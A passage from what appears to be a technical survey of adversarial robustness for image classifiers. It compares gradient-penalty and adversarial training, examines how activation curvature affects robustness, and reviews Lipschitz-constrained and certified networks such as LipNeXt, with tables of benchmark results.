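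In a small study, 11 people judged digits that attacks had changed until a network assigned them to a chosen class. They agreed with the chosen class in 16.4% of cases for penalised networks, compared with 2.0% for undefended networks. Attacks on penalised networks therefore more often had to change what the digit looked like to people.

Finlay and Oberman ran four stronger attacks on 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and LogBarrier (which searches along the decision boundary). The penalty is the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The table converts their CIFAR-10 error rates to accuracy.

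| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

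The paper puts the advantage of adversarial training at about five points, which is the gap at 8/255 between the gradient-penalised network and the network adversarially trained for 2/255. The network with the stronger penalty is 12.7 points behind the one adversarially trained for 8/255, although it has seven points more clean accuracy.

Finlay and Oberman concluded that the penalty did not cause gradient masking. PGD found the closest error for most images, but one of the other attacks found a closer one for a significant portion, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. Their tests predate AutoAttack, so the figures in the table are probably several points too high. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained by the same method as the network in the last row, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack.

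On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman used a squared ℓ2 penalty, which does not match an ℓ∞ attacker. They used a lenient measure of accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. The penalty raised robust accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255.

### Near parity on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results with a similar penalty. They trained a Swin transformer, an image network that processes a picture in small patches, on the objective

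0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the small-ε expansion prescribes for this budget, which makes it the right strength for 6/255. The network started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint and trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, without seeing an attacked image. The adversarially trained network started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint too, and used three PGD steps per update. All robust accuracies in the table are from AutoAttack.

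| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and took 63% as long to train per batch. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

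Since small gradients can stall an attack, the checks for masking carry much of the weight here. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran most of those described in the previous section:

- Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke only another 0.02% of images, and adding further losses and attacks broke another 0.08%.
- Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy. PGD with 100 steps on the penalised network itself left 54%, so its own gradients were more useful to the attacker.
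- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew, and it levelled off as the number of PGD steps increased.

The network is deterministic and differentiable throughout, so an attacker has no random or non-differentiable step to work around. The authors did not design a new attack for it. They argued, reasonably, that AutoAttack already includes attacks that do not rely on the cross-entropy gradient, which the penalty shrinks.

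#### Gradients that follow the edges

Robust networks tend to have input gradients that look like the image, with large values along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this resemblance alone makes a network robust. They trained a network to match the gradient of a likely class's score to a map of the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on clean images.

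The result depended on how they defined the match. When they matched only the absolute values of the gradient to the edges, the network learned gradients that flipped sign from pixel to pixel and gained no robustness. A 2020 defence by Chan and colleagues trained gradients to resemble natural images, and reported 15.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it and measured 0.26%.

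### Why the activation function matters

Earlier networks mostly used ReLU, an activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Swin transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape but no sharp corner. To isolate the effect of this difference, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained all three versions for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty, and separate copies with adversarial training.

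| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty, but only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty had a clean accuracy of just 17%, which shows that its low robust accuracy came from failing to learn the task rather than from the attack.

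This happens because double backpropagation differentiates the slope of each ReLU. The slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. The weight update therefore contains no information about where the corners are. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* derives an extreme case, in which penalising the gradient of a ReLU network's raw score gives no update to the biases, which help position the corners.

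For example, suppose the loss near a training image at x = 0 is 100 · max(0, x − 0.001). The slope at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero and does not push the corner away. An attacker who can move x by 4/255 can still raise the loss by 1.47. Replacing the corner with a smooth bend about 0.001 wide raises the slope at the image to 27. The penalty is then large, and training can reduce it by moving the bend further from the image.

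Finlay and Oberman got some robustness from ReLU networks. Their finite step probably helped, because it can cross a nearby corner, so the penalty reflects the change in slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate.

### Curvature and the reach of the penalty

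Smooth activations make the penalty trainable, but an attacker can still exploit any curvature that remains. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, quantified this with a tighter form of the bound that Zimmer and Karame use for query attacks. For a locally quadratic loss with gradient g and greatest curvature ν, an attacker who needs to raise the loss by c must make a perturbation of length at least

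(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero. It falls to 0.73 for ν = 1, 0.36 for ν = 10 and 0.13 for ν = 100, although the slope at the image is the same in each case. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In their CIFAR-10 network, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

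A small overall slope can also depend on layers cancelling each other out. *DREG* (2026), which penalises the derivatives of individual layers, points out that a network can have a well-behaved input gradient even when some of its layers strongly amplify changes. If one layer multiplies changes by 100 and the next by 0.01, the overall slope is 1. If a perturbation then moves the second layer to a region where its slope is 1, the overall slope becomes 100.

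On the ImageNet network, the penalty reduced curvature along with slope. The maximum curvature at an image averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with around a million for ordinary training. The average gradient length was 0.31 for both robust networks. But as an attack moved away from the image, slope and curvature rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's average departure from linearity between random points within the budget was more than twice as large. These differences probably explain its 4.5-point deficit in robust accuracy.

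#### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' own method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short distance h:

(1/h²) · average of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

The directions z are chosen so that the loss is likely to curve strongly along them, since only a few directions have much curvature. The finite step is essential for ReLU networks because their scores are piecewise linear, so the curvature is zero at almost every point.

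On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE reached 36.3% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 41.4% with a larger network under 20-step PGD. The same architectures reached 43.7% and 45.8% with adversarial training. AutoAttack later reduced the CURE figures to 33.70% and 38.50%. These drops of under three points are similar to the drop for Mądry and colleagues' network, so CURE's robustness was real but modest.

Qin and colleagues' penalty on departures from local linearity did better. Of the 49 models in Croce and Hein's tests, theirs was the only one for which AutoAttack did not lower the reported robust accuracy, giving 52.84% against a reported 52.81%. The original evaluation had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. But during training the method searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the linear approximation is worst, so it is closely related to adversarial training.

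Neither penalty guarantees that the network's prediction for a particular image is robust. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network, and this bound can be used to certify robustness. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the bound is easy to compute because it is the sum of the layers' separate curvature bounds.

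#### When one-step training bends the loss

One-step adversarial training can fail at larger perturbation budgets when nothing controls curvature. By the small-ε expansion, it should behave like a gradient penalty, and it works at small budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 74.72% at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255 for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.00%, although the network still classified 84.89% of clean images correctly.

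In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) traced this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, to the fixed step length. The network can lower its training loss by making the loss surface dip at exactly the distance of the attacked images. One network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy on images moved 6/255 along the attack direction but low accuracy on images moved 2/255.

Their remedy estimates curvature from two gradients that training already computes, at the start and end of each step. If the slope along the step changes a lot, the next batch gets shorter steps. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, a ResNet-18 trained with this method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.42% for plain one-step training.

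A network can't exploit a gradient penalty in the same way, because the penalty depends on the slope of the loss at the image, not on the loss at a fixed distance. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, one-step training of the Swin transformer collapsed even with random starting points. At epoch 57 the network's accuracy was 52% under the one-step attack but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. Training with the penalty stayed stable for all 100 epochs.

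### How sharply should an activation bend?

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives some support to the idea that the smoothest activations are best. It found that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines as adversarial training continues.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found instead that robust accuracy was highest at moderate curvature. They used families of activations with an adjustable parameter α. One is x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends, is α/2. Across two datasets, two network designs and three forms of adversarial training, robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative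 was between 4 and 10. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Adjustable SiLU, α = 14 | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

The gain over ReLU is 3.4 points, based on a single training run per setting. The largest second derivative does not explain the differences between the standard activations, since GELU and ELU have similar values but are 8.6 points apart.

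In a plain feed-forward network, every version of the activation can represent the same functions, because multiplying the weights before it by α and dividing those after it by α turns the α = 1 version into any other. This counts against Yu and colleagues' suggestion that activations with too little curvature limit what a network can express. The optimum must instead come from how training proceeds. Their measurements on networks trained without attacks fit this explanation, because the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which affects how easily training finds a good solution, was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10.

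The networks in the robustness tests all used adversarial training, so the range may not apply to networks trained with a gradient penalty. The ResNet-50 experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, since the penalty worked well there with SiLU and GELU, whose largest second derivatives are below 1.

### The gap as the budget grows

On ImageNet, the penalised Swin transformer trails the adversarially trained one by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The gap roughly triples with the first doubling of the budget and nearly quadruples with the second, about as expected if the cause is the ε² term that the penalty ignores. Under 100 steps of PGD, the gap stays below 10 points up to 32/255, but both networks are close to zero at the largest budgets.

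The near-tie at small budgets is partly due to the comparison network, which was adversarially trained for 4/255. A network trained for a smaller budget would probably do better there. In Finlay and Oberman's experiment, adversarial training for 2/255 gave 83.20% accuracy at that budget, six points higher than adversarial training for 8/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a variant of ResNet-18 reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network had higher clean accuracy, 77.74% against 69.81%. But their adversarially trained network is a weak baseline. PRBench's ResNet-18, also trained with PGD, reached 46.34%, and Yu and colleagues' ReLU version reached 51.37% with a newer form of adversarial training. The penalised network is about 7 points behind the first and 12 behind the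 second.

Combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training adds little. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from the adversarially trained Swin transformer and applied the penalty at attacked images, robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the ImageNet result or published an attack designed specifically for it. Given the checks for masking, the result is unlikely to collapse as the filtering defences did. Replication matters more for the claim of near parity, which rests on one main training recipe and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

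## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

A gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training images. A designer can instead build the network to have a small Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope everywhere. The margin at any image, divided by √2·L, then gives a radius within which no attack can change the prediction. This guarantee is useful only if the designer can compute an upper bound on L and the margins are large relative to that bound.

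### Why multiplying layer norms gives a poor bound

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The ReLU activation has a constant of 1. A change to the network's input grows by at most the product of the layers' constants, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on L.

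The bound is tight only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers return both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. An image with a margin of 1.2 has a radius of 0.85 under the true constant and 0.0085 under the product. With ten such pairs of layers, the product is 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

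Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers work with upper bounds. A local bound, which limits the slope only near one image, can be much tighter than a global one. On networks for handwritten digits, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports certified radii on average 6.14 times larger with local bounds than with a trivial global bound. However, a tighter bound does not move the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training itself has to push the boundary away from the images.

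### Ways to constrain a layer

Parseval networks, an early design from 2017, add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each layer's weight matrix W. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal, meaning it preserves the length of every vector. It takes little extra computation, but training must also reduce the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal. Small excesses in the layers' norms then multiply, so 30 layers with a norm of 1.05 each have a product of 4.3.

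**Spectral normalisation** divides W by its spectral norm, which software usually estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose. If the estimate is accurate, the layer's constant is then at most 1. But the division reduces the stretch in every direction, including those where it was already small. In the two-layer example, the stretches of 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.01, so the pair of layers now multiplies everything by 0.01. The product bound is 1, still 100 times too large, and the margins have shrunk with the true slope. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reduces this side effect with a "spectral soft cap", which mainly lowers the stretches near or above a chosen maximum.

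**Orthogonal layers.** If every layer stretches every direction by exactly 1, the directions always line up, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network. One way to guarantee this is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A), and the exponential of any such matrix is a rotation. In two dimensions, if A has entries a and −a off the diagonal, its exponential rotates the plane by the angle a. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, also gives an orthogonal matrix but uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential. Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that reverse some direction.

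Keeping each layer's weight matrix orthogonal adds computation to every training step, because training has to calculate the matrix and differentiate through the calculation. For ordinary linear layers, the designer can store the matrix after training instead of recalculating it. Convolutions require more computation. Several methods constrain their Fourier transforms, which adds a forward and an inverse transform per layer even after training.

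#### Activations that preserve the gradient

ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, but it removes the difference if both are negative, so the network's slope can be smaller than the Lipschitz bound allows. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights before and after the activation each have a spectral norm of √2, so their product is 2. Scaling both layers to norm 1 reduces the output to |x|/2 and halves the margins.

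The MinMax activation takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. This only reorders them, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. A network with MinMax can compute |x| exactly using layers of norm 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MinMax sorts them, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2.

GroupSort extends the idea to larger groups. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate any Lipschitz function, but the proof constrains the weights in the ℓ∞ norm and may not hold for ℓ2. ReLU networks can do the same with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, if the connections are arranged so that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

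### How tight should the limit be?

Multiplying all the scores by a constant after training does not change the certified radius, but the choice of L matters during training. Cross-entropy levels off once the correct score is far above the others. If L is 1, the scores can be far apart only when the image is far from the decision boundary, so training keeps moving the boundary away from the images, even if this means misclassifying difficult ones. If L is 128, the scores can be far apart even when the image is close to the boundary, so the loss levels off early.

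Chiron and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of L. All budgets in the table are in ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |
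| LiST, larger training margin | 76.93% | 63.06% | 53.04% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.99% | none | 61.88% |

The certified figures can exceed those under attack because the attack budget is 3.5 times the certified radius. A loose bound can still greatly understate robustness. With L = 128, the last fixed value, the network classifies 32.76% of images correctly under attack at 0.5, so it must do at least as well at 0.14, where the certificate covers only 0.77%.

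LiST chooses L automatically. After each pass through the data, it measures whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy, then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if not. Used alone, this procedure settled at an L of about 35. The table row is for a version that also requires a larger margin for the correct class during training, which gave the best certified accuracy. Adversarial training was still almost nine points more accurate under attack and ten points more accurate on clean data.

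### LipNeXt

Most certified networks have been small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this to the computation needed to keep layers orthogonal. They remove most of that computation with two changes, which allowed them to train networks with one and two billion parameters.

#### Updating weights without losing orthogonality

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to W, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt rotates W instead. Leaving aside the rescaling that its Adam optimiser applies, each update has three steps:

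1. Training computes the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. It keeps only the part that turns W without stretching it, A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), which is skew-symmetric.
3. It replaces W with W·exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate. The exponential is a rotation, so W stays orthogonal.

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself, so it has nothing to recompute when it classifies an image. Each training update rotates this matrix using a matrix exponential, exp(E). Large networks use learning rates of around 0.001, which makes each rotation tiny, so LipNeXt can usually approximate the exponential instead of computing it in full, which would normally be the slowest step. When the norm of E is below 0.05, it uses only I + E + E²/2, and the first omitted term has a norm of at most about 0.00002. Larger updates use one or two more terms, and only those with a norm of 1 or more need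 the full exponential. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

These small errors accumulate, so the method replaces each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data. It also steadies training by periodically returning to an earlier W and applying half of the rotation made since then. It doesn't average the two matrices directly because an average of orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. Removing either step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little under one point.

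#### Why the convolutions become shifts

Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. In a depthwise convolution, each channel (one of the network's internal images) has its own kernel. Hu and colleagues state that such a convolution preserves length only if each kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the channel and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. Their theorem assumes that the kernel moves one pixel at a time and that the image wraps round at the edges.

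A convolution with a small kernel can preserve length only if the kernel has a single non-zero weight. The convolution turns a single bright pixel into a copy of the kernel at that position. If it preserves length, the copies from any two different pixels must be at right angles, so the products of their overlapping weights must add up to zero. If the kernel had two or more non-zero weights, we could choose two pixels so that the first non-zero weight of one copy, in reading order, landed on the last non-zero weight of the other. No other non-zero weights would overlap, so the sum would be a single non-zero product. Preserving length also requires the one non-zero weight to be 1 or −1.

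The published proof uses a different argument and has a gap. Its final step relies only on the weights summing to 1 or −1 and their squares summing to 1, but the weights ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ satisfy both conditions. On an image three pixels wide, where copies of the kernel wrap round and overlap twice, these weights do preserve length. The theorem is therefore false for kernels as large as the image, but it is true for kernels up to about half the image's width, which include the usual ones.

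LipNeXt's spatial shift module applies the result directly. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, one sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose undoes the mixing afterwards, so each block of layers can shift a different combination of channels. A second orthogonal matrix follows, then an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which also preserves length. Because the shifts wrap around at the image edges, the network adds a learned signal that marks each position.

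Without shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered them, to 79.0% and 67.4%, possibly because the network then loses information about the features' positions.

#### Accuracy and scale

The table gives LipNeXt's results. All radii are in ℓ2, and "synthetic" means that training included extra images from a generative model.

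| Images | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
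| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The best earlier design was BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues presented in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). With 68 million parameters and no synthetic data, it certified 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at the three radii. At a similar size, LipNeXt certifies 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points more.

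Making a network larger helps less by itself on small datasets. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. More data helps with overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%.

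On ImageNet, larger networks kept improving. In tests on 400 of the classes at a radius of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping certified accuracy after 64 layers. The billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet of 86 million parameters. LipNeXt gains speed by using 16-bit arithmetic and avoiding Fourier transforms.

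LipNeXt's accuracy advantage over BRONet on ImageNet is smaller than their difference in size suggests. BRONet with synthetic data reached 40.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, half a point less than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without such data. A separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. This is eight points above the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, but well below the 57% and 37% that Cohen and colleagues obtained with randomised smoothing in 2019. LipNeXt's certificate needs only one pass through the network and has no statistical error, whereas theirs required 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

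### Transformers

Attention makes transformers, the networks behind most language models, harder to constrain. An attention layer replaces the vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) with a weighted average over the vectors for all the tokens. The weights depend on products of these vectors, so the layer in effect multiplies its input by itself, and its slope grows with the size of the input.

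Suppose a dot-product self-attention layer receives three tokens represented by the single numbers t, s and −s. Its output at the first token is the average of the three, with weights proportional to exp(t·t), exp(t·s) and exp(−t·s). At t = 0, the slope of this output with respect to t is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100. Since s can be any size, the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

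Skip connections also make it harder to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. If a block has a constant of 1, adding its input to its output can double a change in the input, so the bound for 20 such blocks in sequence is about a million.

Newhouse and colleagues addressed both problems in a language model with 145 million parameters. They divided the attention products by a larger constant, limited the size of the token vectors and the weights, and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average of the block's input and output. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors and whose slope has no useful limit. When they held every weight matrix to a norm of 1, using a spectral norm adjusted for layer size, the whole model had a Lipschitz constant below 10. It predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained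 baseline.

Matching the baseline required a norm limit of 16 per matrix and four times as much training text. Because the limits multiply through the layers, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant was 10²⁶⁴. An intermediate model reached 36.5% accuracy with a bound of 10¹¹⁰. Both bounds are too large to certify robustness, whatever the margin.

The true Lipschitz constants are probably far smaller than these bounds. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, though an attacker might cause larger values than ordinary text does. Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two small CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% clean accuracy. The network with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly as the attack budget grew than the one with a bound of 7,619, so a smaller upper bound can accompany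 real robustness even when it is loose.

In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) change attention itself by subtracting a small multiple η of the attention average from the token being updated. In one dimension, if the other tokens stay fixed and lie between −s and s, the slope of the average with respect to the updated token is a variance between 0 and s². The layer's slope is 1 minus the product of η and that variance, so it stays between −1 and 1 if η is at most 2/s². They prove that transformers built this way can approximate any suitably Lipschitz function with a single output. The result is theoretical. The layer's sensitivity to changes in the other tokens is bounded, but the bound may exceed 1.

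### What a certificate settles

If the bound on L is correct, no adaptive attack within the certified radius can succeed, however much the attacker knows about the network. Masked gradients do not affect this guarantee, because the proof does not rely on failed attacks as evidence. The certificate also takes almost no time to compute. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, certification in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) was about 600 times faster than with randomised smoothing.

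Attacks are still useful for measuring how much robustness is left unproven. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) collects certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at the same ℓ2 budget of 36/255. CPL and LiResNet are networks with skip connections, and LipShiFT is a vision transformer that uses shifts instead of attention.

| Network | Images | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
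| CPL | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 71.3% | 64.4% |
| LiResNet, synthetic data | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| LiResNet, synthetic data | CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 55.5% | 50.1% |
| LiResNet, synthetic data | Tiny-ImageNet | 48.4% | 42.9% | 37.0% |
| LipShiFT | CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% |
| LipShiFT | Tiny-ImageNet | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28.1% |

For CPL and LiResNet, certified accuracy is four to seven points below accuracy under attack, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. One cause of the gap is that the certificate allows the scores to move by Lε in any direction, while real changes to the image can produce only some of those movements. The gap is too small for loose certificates to be the main reason these networks trail adversarially trained ones. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, the Lipschitz networks were also less robust under attack than the adversarially trained ones.

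LipShiFT's smaller gap on CIFAR-10 needs checking. Menon and colleagues multiply their bound on L by one minus the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). PyTorch, the software they used, does not scale the network down this way at test time, so the correction appears to make the certified radii too large. In their tests, certified accuracy rose with the dropout rate, and they attributed this to the correction.

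#### What lies outside the certificate

An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget. BRONet has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy fell to 68.8% at 2/255 and to 21.0% at 8/255, compared with 44.04% at 8/255 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Methods that directly certify ℓ∞ robustness reach about 35% at 8/255, with clean accuracy of around 50%.

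The certificate also does not cover changes larger than its radius, even when they are measured in the same norm. The best LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at the usual radius and 55.8% at three times that radius, which is still slightly smaller than the standard attack budget of 0.5.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a deployed network can also certify a wrong answer because the true label is not available to it. Errors are common on difficult datasets. The largest LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with about 16% for the ordinarily trained Swin transformer in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments.

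Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the software that applies it rounds numbers. The usual estimate of a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the radius comes out 38% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a model that such software certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which relies on low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

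## Kernel models: what the norm promises and what attacks find

Lipschitz networks need special layers because nobody can compute a large network's exact Lipschitz constant. For a trained kernel model, however, the RKHS norm ‖f‖ can be computed from the weights and kernel values, and it limits how far a change to the input can move the output.

### From the norm to a guaranteed radius

The kernel k maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in the RKHS, so that the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) equals the similarity k(x, x′). The model's output is also an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩.

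1. The difference between two outputs is therefore f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩.
2. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.
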